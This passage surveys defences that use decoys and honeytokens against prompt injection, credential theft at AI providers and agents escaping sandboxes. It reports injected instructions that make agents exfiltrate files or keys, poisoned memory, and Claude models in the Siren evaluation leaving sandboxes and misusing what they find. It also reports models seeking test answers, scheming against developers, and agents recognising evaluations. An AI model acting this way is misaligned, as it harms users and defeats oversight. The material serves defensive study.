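Other systems try to catch the same attacks without decoys. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the injected text and very little on what the user asked for. Their software therefore runs the agent twice:

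1. The original run has everything in the context, including Dana's request to pay Alice.
2. The masked run has the same tool results but replaces Dana's request with a neutral one that normally requires no tools.
3. The software saves every tool call from the masked run. If the original run makes a similar call, at that step or later, the alarm goes off.

In the example with the bank transfer, a clean list of transactions gives the masked run no reason to pay anyone. If the masked run nevertheless tries to send 500 dollars to the DE89 account, the idea must have come from the list. The original run may pay Alice first and the stranger afterwards, which is why the software keeps the earlier calls. In symbols, with $C$ for the original run's current calls and $H$ for the saved ones, the alarm goes off when

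$$\max_{c \in C,\; h \in H} \mathrm{sim}(c,h) > \theta$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity of two calls' embeddings and $\theta$ is a threshold. A suspicious call in the masked run alone is not enough. If the original run ignores the stranger, no calls match and Dana's task continues.

MELON could in principle catch the theft of the salary file, because its test does not depend on whether the supplier's address is on a list. The masked run would also try to send the file, although nobody had asked for it. But MELON can raise false alarms, because a masked run can imitate the tool results it sees and make calls that may happen to match what the user wanted. Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by replacing Dana's request with the neutral one instead of deleting it, combining the tool results into one text, and showing the model two sample conversations. Even so, *AgentShield*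 gives MELON a false-alarm rate of 9.28%, which would mean about 93 interruptions in every 1,000 harmless runs.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asks a second language model whether each tool result contains an injected instruction. If so, the model copies out the instruction, and software deletes the matching text and gives the rest to the agent. GPT-4 rejected up to 93% of clean texts when Liu and colleagues asked it a similar question in 2023. Shi and colleagues attribute their better results to newer models and more careful wording.

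They tested both approaches on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent, and worded each attack four ways. An attack counted as successful if any wording worked.

| Defence | False alarms, per clean tool result | Missed injections | Attacks that succeeded | Runs where the agent did only the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% | 64.27% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% | 51.35% |
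| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 68.68% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 72.02% |
| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | 38.63% | 46.38% |
| MELON | – | – | 3.18% | 58.62% |

DataSentinel, the trained known-answer detector, missed nearly half of the injections here, which fits the earlier evidence that it transfers badly to new kinds of text. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded more than half the time on GPT-4.1, whereas Rassul and Rashid's prompts succeeded at most 10% of the time on any of their models. The two studies used different models and attacks, and Shi and colleagues gave each attack four chances. AgentShield might have had many more successful attacks to detect if it had faced Shi and colleagues' wordings.

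A comparison of false alarms has to take the units into account. AgentShield's figure is 0 out of 485 complete runs, while PromptArmor's rates are per tool result. If an agent reads ten results in a run and the errors are independent, PromptArmor's rate of 0.56% becomes

$$1 - (1-0.0056)^{10} \approx 5.5\%$$

of runs with at least one false alarm. With GPT-4o it would be about 0.7%. A false alarm also does less damage in PromptArmor, because the software removes a passage and lets the agent continue. Dana might receive a summary with a sentence missing and never know.

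AgentShield needs far less computation than the other two. Its checks add less than 50 milliseconds to a tool call and require no extra language model calls, while PromptArmor requires one for every tool result. PromptArmor acts earlier, before the agent has read the injected text, but its second model has to read that text, so an attacker can try to mislead it. Shi and colleagues report that PromptArmor withstood attacks designed to do this.

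None of these tests measures all three systems on the same attacks and the same model. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested a range of defences on open-source agents and found high false-alarm rates and no single defence that covered every type of attack. Since a fake tool adds almost no overhead, an operator could add one to an agent that already has PromptArmor or a list of permitted values. It would then be useful to know how many successful attacks the fake tool catches that the other defence misses, which Rassul and Rashid do not report.

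## Can planted secrets show that prompts or credentials have been stolen?

AgentShield runs in the operator's own software, where it checks for fake passwords before an agent sends them anywhere, so it can't detect a theft that happens elsewhere. Many operators pay another company to run the model, and each request they send contains the model's whole context, including the system prompt. The operator can't monitor who reads it there. A live honeytoken is a planted secret that raises an alarm wherever somebody uses it, so it can reveal some of these thefts.

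### How using a secret raises an alarm

| Secret | What sets off the alarm | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Access key to a cloud account | Somebody tries the key, even just to see whether it works | The time, the network address, often the program, and what the person tried to do |
| Web address | A person or program opens the link | The time, the network address and often the program |
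| Domain name | A program looks up the name, even if it never connects to the site | The time, and usually the address of a lookup service instead of the reader's own |

The security company Dragos used real access keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, that belonged to empty accounts with full logging, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. A thief who tries one gains nothing, but AWS records the attempt. Links and domain names lead to servers that the defender controls, which log their use. Unlike the beacons in the Columbia decoy documents, an access key works whichever program the thief reads it in, but only if the thief tries it.

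Planted secrets reveal theft even when the defender never sees the stolen text again, whereas a scanner has to find a prompt canary in the model's output.

### One secret per prompt

Dragos put different secrets in each prompt, much as a canary trap uses numbered copies, and recorded the model, route and privacy setting for each. A single use of a key then identifies the exact request it came from. If every prompt contained the same key, an alarm would show only that somebody had read at least one of them.

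It doesn't identify the company that leaked the request. Operators often send requests to a router, a company that passes them on to providers, which run the models. Some providers pass them on again, and every company along the way can read them. A defender can narrow this down by comparing many keys sent by different routes, as in these invented results:

| Route | Keys planted | Keys later used |
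|---|---|---|
| Router A to provider P | 100 | 40 |
| Router B to provider P | 100 | 38 |
| Router A to provider Q | 100 | 0 |
| Router B to provider Q | 100 | 0 |

The leak is probably at provider P, or at a company that P forwards requests to, because the choice of router makes almost no difference.

Comparisons like this are harder when some of the companies are hidden. KBY Technologies describes two ways Dragos looked for them. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next system's error message in its own, so the final message showed the chain of systems. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

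### Three breaches at AI providers

From July 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts with planted secrets to widely used AI services. Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November. Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July.

In the largest breach, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys. Each key appeared in only one request, and Dragos had sent all of these requests to the same provider in several brief windows in late October. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers stole every request in those windows. A request counts as stolen only if somebody later uses a secret from it, so the attackers must have copied all of the requests and then tried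 something from each one. However, Dragos may have drawn the windows around the requests that raised alarms, in which case the 100% depends partly on where it set the boundaries. The lack of alarms outside the windows also doesn't show that the attackers had stopped copying, since they may have copied other requests without trying the keys.

Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, at the provider's "front door". KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. An attacker who stole an error log containing the rejected requests would have left the same evidence. The difference matters to customers because a provider can prevent the theft of old logs by not keeping them, but that doesn't stop someone from copying requests as they arrive.

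In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt after processing it. Moore wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside", which is true if the attacker copied live requests. If the attacker took them from storage, the provider had also broken its promise. A used key can't show whether the requests were copied live or taken from storage.

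Dragos also concludes that one attacker had probably broken into two of the providers, because somebody used secrets from both almost immediately from a single rented server. One buyer could have obtained keys from two thieves, but the speed makes this less likely. It is easier to accept the conclusion that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers handled the planted prompts alongside ordinary ones and the attackers had no apparent reason to take only the decoys.

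The account logs also show what the attackers wanted. They tested some keys within hours, listed stored files, searched for more passwords and tried to create new users to keep their access. In total, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. On 1 November, the attacker behind the late-October thefts began using ARTEX, an AI-driven security-testing tool, but only to check that keys they already had still worked.

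Together AI's *Security event* tells customers about a leak of prompts from June and July 2026. The company had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing, Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. An AI coding agent then mistakenly published a credential for the private store, and an outsider used it to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts. The decoys could reveal that someone had read the prompts, but only the company could discover that its own agent had published the credential. Dragos did not name the three providers, so Together AI may or may not be one of them.

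### Sellers who read the prompts

Some of the leaks required no break-in, because sellers on one online marketplace offered access to models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected customers' prompts. The Hacker News describes a person on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. The same computer then tested several planted AWS keys. One of those keys had gone through a different router, which was forwarding some requests to the marketplace without telling its customers. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped forwarding requests there.

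### The lab that opened the links

A program run by a Chinese AI lab opened planted links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October. It opened links from about two thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection. The same program also opened links from prompts that Dragos sent to American companies that resell the lab's models, so the information had reached the lab through those companies.

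Moore's post did not name the lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that had exposed data even when users opted out of storage. anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the explanation MiniMax published on 24 November. According to the company, its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ones marked for zero data retention, stored the addresses in logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had found no other sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It turned the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses from its security logs.

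An automatic security check could reasonably explain many of the opened links. It fits less well with the delay reported in 송 (2026), *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, a Korean news report that says test links were opened 40 to 130 hours later. A check meant to stop dangerous links would be more useful if it ran at once, though a system that works through old logs could cause such a delay. Somebody also tried to download private software projects mentioned in the prompts, using a program for copying such projects. This happened only with that lab's models, and a security check of web addresses would not normally include it.

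Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concludes that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the link could also have come from a log that contained only web addresses, like the one MiniMax describes. The people in the chat may have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint. Either way, the provider's side still had the complete link after 24 days.

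### What the router did

OpenRouter, a large router, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew zero data retention status from 125 endpoints, each an access point for a particular model at a particular provider. Dragos had flagged some of the providers, and OpenRouter added other endpoints as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and says the findings did not show a breach of its own systems.

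The removal of three providers does not confirm the three breaches. OpenRouter had not named the removed providers by 1 December, and KBY Technologies points out that neither company says whether they are the same three. OpenRouter could also have removed a provider for ignoring privacy settings. It now plans to run similar tests continuously, and wants assurances from providers before it restores the status of any endpoint.

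### Stolen keys tried within ten seconds

Dragos learned of a theft only when somebody used a key. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) could observe most of the thefts directly. The author and a colleague put fake settings files containing AWS keys on a group of honeypots they run. The honeypots recorded who took the files, and the keys raised a separate alarm when somebody used them.

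From 29 August to 3 September 2026, six machines rented from Google's cloud service took 52 or 53 sets of keys (the post gives both numbers). Posing as AI companies' web crawlers, they requested files where programmers keep passwords for AI services. On the first day, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets. Ten seconds later, it tried 19 times to use the cheapest of Amazon's own text models on Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models. On the last day, a machine in Brussels tried a stolen key ten seconds after taking it. According to the post's summary, the machines tried keys within ten seconds of every theft, but the detailed account gives timings for only these two.

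AWS refused all of the attempts because the keys came with a rule denying everything. Another group of thieves could still find out from AWS which account a key belonged to, which made the key look genuine. They used the keys from different machines than the ones they had stolen them with, so the IP address in an alarm may not belong to the original thief.

The Brussels theft also shows why it helps to have two alarms. That machine never appeared in the honeypots' own records, whose last entry came 20 minutes before the theft, so hrbrmstr knew about it only because of the alarm on the key.

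### An intrusion at Grafana Labs

Grafana Labs caught an intruder in much the same way in April 2025. Its *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how someone exploited a faulty automated process on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to steal secrets from five of the company's public projects. The intruder then ran TruffleHog, a program that checks whether stolen passwords and keys still work. When TruffleHog queried AWS for the owner of a planted key, the security team received an alert.

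Grafana Labs had planted some keys where every project could read them, which could reveal a theft from any project. It had planted others in individual projects, which could show where a theft had happened. The company identified the entry point from the alarm and says that it contained the intrusion within minutes. It found no changes to its code and no access to customer data. The intruder had deleted some of the evidence from GitHub, but the team had already received the alarm.

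The "minutes" cover only the response after the alarm. The account omits how long the intruder had the key before testing it, so we can't tell how quickly the company discovered the theft. The tool also had to contact AWS to set off the alarm, so attackers who can recognise a planted key without contacting anyone can avoid triggering it.

### Thieves who never try the keys

A planted secret reveals a theft only when someone uses it, and a thief can read a prompt without using anything in it. Someone who wants a company's business plans doesn't need to test its passwords, and a marketplace seller who collects prompts to train another model might never open a link. Dragos found only the sellers who tried something, so its results don't show how many others kept the prompts without visibly using them.

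Adding more secrets can't solve this. Suppose a thief steals $N$ requests, a share $q$ of them contain a planted key, and the thief has a probability $t$ of testing any keys at all. If a thief who tests keys tries each one with probability $u$, independently, the chance of an alarm is

$$t\left[1-(1-qu)^N\right]$$

Suppose an operator plants a key in one request in every thousand, and a thief steals 5,000 requests. A thief who tests every key has a 99.3% chance of setting off an alarm. If only 60% of thieves test any keys, the overall chance of an alarm falls to just under 60%, and planting more keys can't raise it above 60%. Nobody knows $t$, the share who test keys, for people who steal prompts, because thieves who test nothing don't appear in the data. A honeypot that records both thefts and uses could help to estimate it, but people who raid public web servers for keys may behave differently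 from an AI provider's employees or resellers.

Varied bait helps here, as it did at Columbia. For example, a link to a supposed contract might attract a thief who has no use for passwords. Invented facts can also work if the stolen text later appears in public. A website owner could show each visitor a different invented fact, then ask chatbots about those facts to find out which visitor had been collecting pages for which chatbot. These methods don't detect a thief who reads the text but neither acts on it nor reveals it.

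Thieves who do use the secrets also decide when the alarm goes off. The delays in these cases ranged from seconds to weeks:

| Case | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot keys | Thieves tried keys on Bedrock | 10 seconds after the theft, in two cases |
| Largest Dragos breach | Attackers tested AWS keys | Within hours, for some keys |
| Links sent to MiniMax models | Somebody or some program opened them | 40 to 130 hours after the prompt |
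| Link posted on Feishu | Six devices opened it | 24 days after the prompt |

If an alarm comes after ten seconds, the thief may still be at work, but could already have started using any real keys in the file. A company that replaces its keys every night might leave them working for most of a day. If an alarm comes after 24 days, replacing the keys may still prevent some harm, but the thief has had plenty of time to read the rest of the prompt.

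An alarm about one planted key is a reason to replace the real keys sent with it, even before there is evidence that anyone has used them. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, similarly told customers who had used three of the models to treat every secret they had sent as exposed, and to check the answers as well as the prompts for passwords and private links.

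## Can decoys reveal an agent that exceeds its task or changes its goals?

An operator can see everything its own agent reads, so a decoy can raise the alarm as soon as the agent finds it. Dragos couldn't watch the thieves read its prompts, so it had to wait until they used a key. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic published a method that uses this visibility and is meant to detect agents that exceed their task or escape a sandbox, a workspace that restricts what they can open, run or connect to. The method works the same way whether or not an attacker sent the agent to the decoy, so the operator still has to work out why it went there.

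### Where a wrong goal comes from

The stranger's email redirected Dana's assistant for one session. The context disappears when that session ends, and the next one starts again from the operator's instructions.

The change lasts longer if the stranger's text gets into something the assistant reads every time it starts, such as its saved notes about Dana's preferences. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also mentions project instruction files, shared workspaces and the saved state of long-running agents. An injection in any of these comes back at the start of every session, even if Dana has deleted the original email.

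An agent can also pursue an aim its operator never set, with no outsider involved. In the same article, Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. These models were still doing the assigned work, but in ways nobody had asked for. A model could also hide an aim unrelated to its work.

Decoys can catch some of the resulting actions and will miss others:

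| Source of the wrong goal | An act that a decoy could catch | An act that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text, for one session | Finding a fake password while searching for real ones | Deleting next week's appointments |
| Injected text in saved notes | Opening a restricted folder in a later session | Favouring one supplier in every summary |
| The model itself | Leaving the sandbox to get a missing credential | Weakening a safety check in code that it may edit |

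The alarm looks the same in every row. The operator can search the session's context, and then the saved notes, for an injected instruction. If neither contains one, the aim may have come from the model, or the agent may have misunderstood which files it was allowed to use.

### Blocking the next request

A model can act on a tool result only after the software around it has sent the result to the model. Anthropic's method interrupts the agent at this point:

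1. The operator generates a random string and plants it where the agent has no reason to go.
2. If the agent goes there anyway, a tool returns the string along with whatever else it found.
3. The software adds this result to the context and sends the context to the model as the next request.
4. An inference hook inspects the request before the model processes it, finds the string and returns an error. The model never reads the result.

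Suppose Dana's assistant is allowed to use Dana's mail and files but not the payroll folder, which somebody has left open by mistake. The operator has put the string `r8Kq2VtZ` in every file in that folder. Dana asks the assistant to repay a new colleague's travel expenses, and when it can't find the bank details, it tries the payroll folder. The tool opens a file, but the hook blocks the next request to the model, so the model never sees the account number. Dana gets an error message, and the operator learns that the folder is open and that the assistant went into it.

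*Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists other places for the strings, including the names of servers where agents should never run, network services outside the agent's task, and the stored secrets of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Anthropic recommends using at least eight random characters and keeping the string short enough to survive when a tool cuts off long output. As with prompt canaries, accidental matches should be extremely rare. The string can also be a password or access key for a service that the defender monitors, so that any attempt to use it triggers a second alarm.

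Anthropic originally launched the hooks in August for companies that wanted to check what data their employees were sending to Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*). Every prompt and tool result goes to a server that the customer controls, and Claude continues only if the server allows it. Customers can start in "shadow mode", which lets everything through while they monitor the traffic. An operator could use this mode to count how often honeytokens appear in real work before using them to block anything.

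Because the hook acts after the tool has run, it can stop the agent from using what it found but can't restore a file that the agent has already deleted. It also suits only places where reading is itself a violation. If the operator put the string among Dana's own files, a request to summarise the folder would trigger the hook. An alarm that responds only to a forbidden use of the fake data, as in the loan experiment, makes more sense there.

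Some agents delegate work to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own contexts. Anthropic's researchers warn that when a honeytoken stops a subagent, the main agent may look for a way around the error, for example by having the subagent encode its output. Their open-source version of the hook therefore includes the token in the error message by default. If the main agent then includes that message in its next request, the hook blocks that request too. An outsider who learned a token could use it to block the organisation's requests, so operators need to replace any token that leaks.

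Another gap is that the hook checks only what enters the context. Anthropic describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that looked routine. Its setup steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A honeytoken in that file would have stopped the agent if the agent had first read the file into its context. But an agent can write one command that reads, encodes and sends a file without displaying it. The hook would find nothing, and the defender would have to wait for the thief to try the decoy key.

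### The replay of 1,294 escapes

Anthropic tested the method on sessions from an evaluation called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the evaluation gives models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes and puts something outside that would help them finish. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 environments. The help might be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use anything outside. Each weak sandbox runs inside a much stronger one with no internet access, so an escape does no real damage.

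A tripwire outside the weak sandbox recorded each escape. Afterwards the researchers replayed the sessions to see how often a honeytoken had appeared in the model's context. Pogorelec gives these results:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,753 |
| Tripwire recorded an escape | 1,294 |
| A honeytoken would have blocked a request | 1,209 |
| Escape with no block | 85 |

The detection rate is 93% (1,209 of 1,294 successful escapes). In 11 of the 1,209 detected cases, the model had seen the secret before it was blocked. Excluding these lowers the rate to 92.6%. If the secret in such a case is a real password, the operator has to replace it as well as stop the agent.

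This is the best evidence so far that honeytokens can catch an agent outside its permitted area. It is based on many more successes than the 129 behind AgentShield's main figure, and the decoys worked without a list of approved addresses. But the escapes were also counted using a tripwire, so the 1,294 sessions exclude any in which an agent got out without touching it. The 93% is therefore the share of escapes already caught by that tripwire that the honeytokens also detected.

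The researchers also built the weaknesses themselves, using misconfigurations, logic errors and publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so they knew where an agent would end up if it got through. An operator has to plant tokens without knowing which part of the sandbox will fail, and an agent that finds a new way out may arrive somewhere with no tokens. The 85 misses may also be concentrated in a few of the 26 environments. If so, a company whose systems resemble those would have much less protection than the average suggests.

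A replay also can't show how an agent would react to the error. Some would presumably stop, while others might try again or encode their output as Anthropic's researchers fear. A live trial could come out better or worse than the 93% depending on whether it counts alarms or containment, since a blocked agent that gets through on its second attempt has set off an alarm but hasn't been contained by the hook.

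### What an escape reveals about motive

Siren records whether models leave the sandbox and what they do outside it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for six Claude models, tested without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The four newest, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. The rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, the two older models.

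We can use these figures to estimate what an alarm would mean. If $m$ is the share of scenarios with misaligned use and $r$ is the share in which the model reached outside, the share of crossings that led to misaligned use is

$$\frac{m}{r}$$

For the four newest models, the share of crossings that led to misaligned use must lie between 0.6/32 and 1.6/21, or about 2% and 8%. If every crossing had set off a honeytoken, at least 92 out of 100 alarms would have come from agents that looked outside, or tried to, without misusing anything. For Mythos 5, at least 26 out of 100 crossings led to misaligned use, because $r$ can't be more than 100%. An operator should therefore draw different conclusions about what the agent was doing when the same alarm comes from different generations of models.

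In those 92 cases the agent had gone, or tried to go, where it shouldn't, so the alarms would not be false in the usual sense. Most operators would want to know about this whatever the agent's motive. But the alarms are poor evidence that a model has turned against its operator.

The effect of clearer instructions supports this interpretation. When the researchers named the type of sandbox in the system prompt and listed six rules, models became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. One rule was to stop and report if the task needed something the model didn't have. A model whose goal was to get out would have little reason to change its behaviour because of the rules, unless it expected somebody to check. Many of the crossings probably came from models that treated a weak boundary as part of the problem to solve.

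The wording of the task also mattered more than pressure. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. In five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when the researchers removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Operators often have good reasons to write such instructions. But an operator who tells an agent to "check everywhere" and plants honeytokens widely will get alarms caused partly by the instruction.

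Giving models a tool to report weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 points. When the researchers combined this tool with the clearer rules and auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, models reached outside in no more than 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. These steps require little effort, and it makes sense to take them before relying on honeytokens because preventing unnecessary crossings leaves fewer alarms to investigate.

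Anthropic stresses that Siren's rates do not measure how often agents escape in real use, where fewer tasks combine a weak sandbox with a tempting file nearby. The replay is even further from ordinary conditions, since agents escaped in 74% of its sessions, compared with 21% to 32% for the newest models. The recordings therefore probably came from older models or from conditions that made escape more likely. The newest models might find fewer or more honeytokens per escape, depending on how much they look around outside the sandbox.

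### When the instruction is in the agent's memory

In *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory* (September 2024), security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text from an untrusted website or document could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's saved memories. The macOS app then sent the user's messages and the chatbot's replies to an outside server, in later conversations as well as the first. OpenAI has since fixed the app. A fake password in one of those later conversations would also have gone to the attacker, and could have raised an alarm if the attacker had tried it.

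A lasting instruction gives decoys more chances. If each affected session has a probability $r$ of touching a decoy, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm in $n$ sessions is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If $r$ is 5%, which would be poor for a single session, the chance reaches 64% after 20 sessions. This helps only if the instruction sometimes leads the agent towards a decoy. If the instruction is to recommend a particular supplier, $r$ stays at zero however long the attack lasts.

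Responding to an alarm is also harder. Ending the session is enough to stop an instruction that exists only in the context, but a poisoned note would reload when Dana next opened the assistant, so the operator has to inspect the saved notes. The email that caused the problem may have arrived weeks before the alarm. An operator who looked only at the session that set off the decoy could wrongly conclude that no outsider was involved and the model had acted on an aim of its own. Recording when each note was saved and what the agent had been reading at the time would help.

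After its February exercise, Anthropic used a canary to mark dangerous text instead of a secret. Employees had shared the malicious prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and one of them pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The company added a canary string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text. An operator could also search saved notes for the string to find out whether the text had spread there, but this works only for text the operator already knows is dangerous.

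Anthropic expects that classifiers will have to check unknown text that an agent loads at the start of each session. It describes poisoned memory as a growing threat as agents save more between sessions, but does not report how often such attacks succeed or how many a classifier would catch.

### Harm through permitted tools

Suppose a printing company called Northgate sends Dana a quote with hidden text, and the assistant saves a note that Dana prefers Northgate for all printing. When the printer contract is about to expire, Dana asks for a comparison of the offers. The assistant reads the emails, puts Northgate first and leaves out a cheaper offer. It has used only the mail tool and its own notes, as it would for an honest comparison. Even if the operator had put a honeytoken in every restricted folder and a decoy tool beside every real one, none of them would have raised an alarm.

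Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in a user's workspace could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key to Anthropic's own service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The software that controlled outgoing traffic allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work. The agent never left its sandbox or used an unapproved address. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that carry any key except the one issued for that session.

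A fake password among those files might have revealed the theft later, if the attacker had tried to use it. It would not reveal Northgate's attack this way, because no data leaves. Decoys depend on an agent touching something its task does not require, but a changed goal can alter how the agent does the task without making it touch anything extra.

I think honeytokens can help detect the most serious goals in an agent with narrow permissions, such as one that can only read and summarise mail. To copy itself to another machine, switch off its monitoring or gain control of other systems, such an agent would usually need credentials or access that its operator had withheld. It might therefore have to search in the places where honeytokens work best. The argument is weaker for agents with broad permissions, and permissions are growing. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused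 to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that this level of access is now routine. An agent with such access could do serious damage without exceeding its permissions.

If $c$ is the share of harmful goals that require a crossing and $d$ is the chance that a honeytoken catches an agent that crosses, the share of harmful goals that decoys can catch is at most

$$c\,d$$

If $c$ were one half, the replay's $d$ of 93% would give about 47%, and even a perfect honeytoken would give only 50%. Nobody has measured $c$, and it gets smaller each time an operator gives an agent more access.

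Defenders can also put the bait inside the permitted area. *AutoHoney* does this with honeypots in software projects. Each honeypot gives the agent a realistic opportunity to pursue a goal that conflicts with the developer's, such as sabotaging oversight while tidying code. The researchers then examine what the agent did. This can detect sabotage through permitted edits, because the researchers know in advance what sabotage would look like at that point. An operator would need to prepare a honeypot for each kind of harm, because one that tests for weakened oversight wouldn't reveal that the same agent favours Northgate.

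The researchers tested several leading models on four real codebases. They gave the models conflicting goals through the system prompt, planted documentation, or cues in the code, so the study is also relevant to poisoned notes. Even a harmless instruction to promote mechanical pencils led to a substantial amount of scheming, meaning covert action on a goal that the developers did not want. Scheming depended most on whether the model had a conflicting goal, how severe the threat to that goal was, and how broad the model's task was. As in Siren, urgency had little effect. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the study does not measure how often models develop conflicting goals by themselves.

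### Looking for a change inside the model

A detector that measures the model's internal activity could in principle notice a changed goal before the agent touches anything. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Are You Still on Track!?*, which introduced a set of tools called TaskTracker. They used the term "task drift" for a model's departure from the user's instructions after it reads outside text. Their software records the model's activations once after the user's request and again after the outside text. It then subtracts one from the other:

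$$\Delta = a(\text{request and outside text}) - a(\text{request alone})$$

A simple classifier decides whether the difference looks like the effect of ordinary information or a new instruction. Its AUROC was close to 1 on data unlike its training data, and it recognised malicious instructions without being trained on any attacks. In Dana's original case, the email about passwords should produce a different kind of change from an email about a printer contract. The detector doesn't need the assistant to drop the summary, so it doesn't rely on the displacement assumption that weakens canary instructions.

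The subtraction can hide an instruction that is present from the start. If the assistant loads a poisoned note before Dana's request, the note affects both measurements, and much of its effect may cancel out. An aim that comes from the model's training is also present in both. TaskTracker is therefore best suited to an instruction that arrives during a session. The operator of an agent with a memory would have to take the first measurement before loading any notes.

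Later probes use other comparisons. Chauhan and Revankar's detector compares activations with their usual values on harmless prompts. Since those prompts wouldn't contain the poisoned note, the note's effect would not cancel out in the same way. But they built the detector to find requests for credentials, so it might not detect a preference for Northgate. Ye and colleagues' probes measure whether a model treats text as coming from the user, a tool or its own reasoning. This could help explain why a model acts on a poisoned note, but a model can identify the source of every passage correctly and still have an aim that its operator didn't set.

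### Does the agent suspect a test?

Results from Siren or AutoHoney are a good guide to ordinary use only if models behave the same way when they suspect a test. In AutoHoney's tests, suspicion usually suppressed scheming, but some models took the bait even after recognising the evaluation. A low rate of misbehaviour in a test may therefore be partly due to models suspecting that they are being tested.

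A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort Siren's results in either direction. The model might stay inside the sandbox because it expects to be watched, or leave because it mistakes a badly built sandbox for a puzzle it is supposed to solve. The second possibility has a precedent in Anthropic's report that a Claude model worked out which benchmark it was taking and then decrypted the answer key.

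At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use and how inclined they were to do so. They could read the full chain of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons, for the three Claude models but not for GPT-5. Without it, researchers can easily miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested if its answers never mention it.

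In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to learn all it could about why it was there. It concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name from a username, and reconstructed a timeline of research from a list of more than a thousand models. The researchers hid more details after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Because they had told it to investigate, the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would do so during ordinary work.

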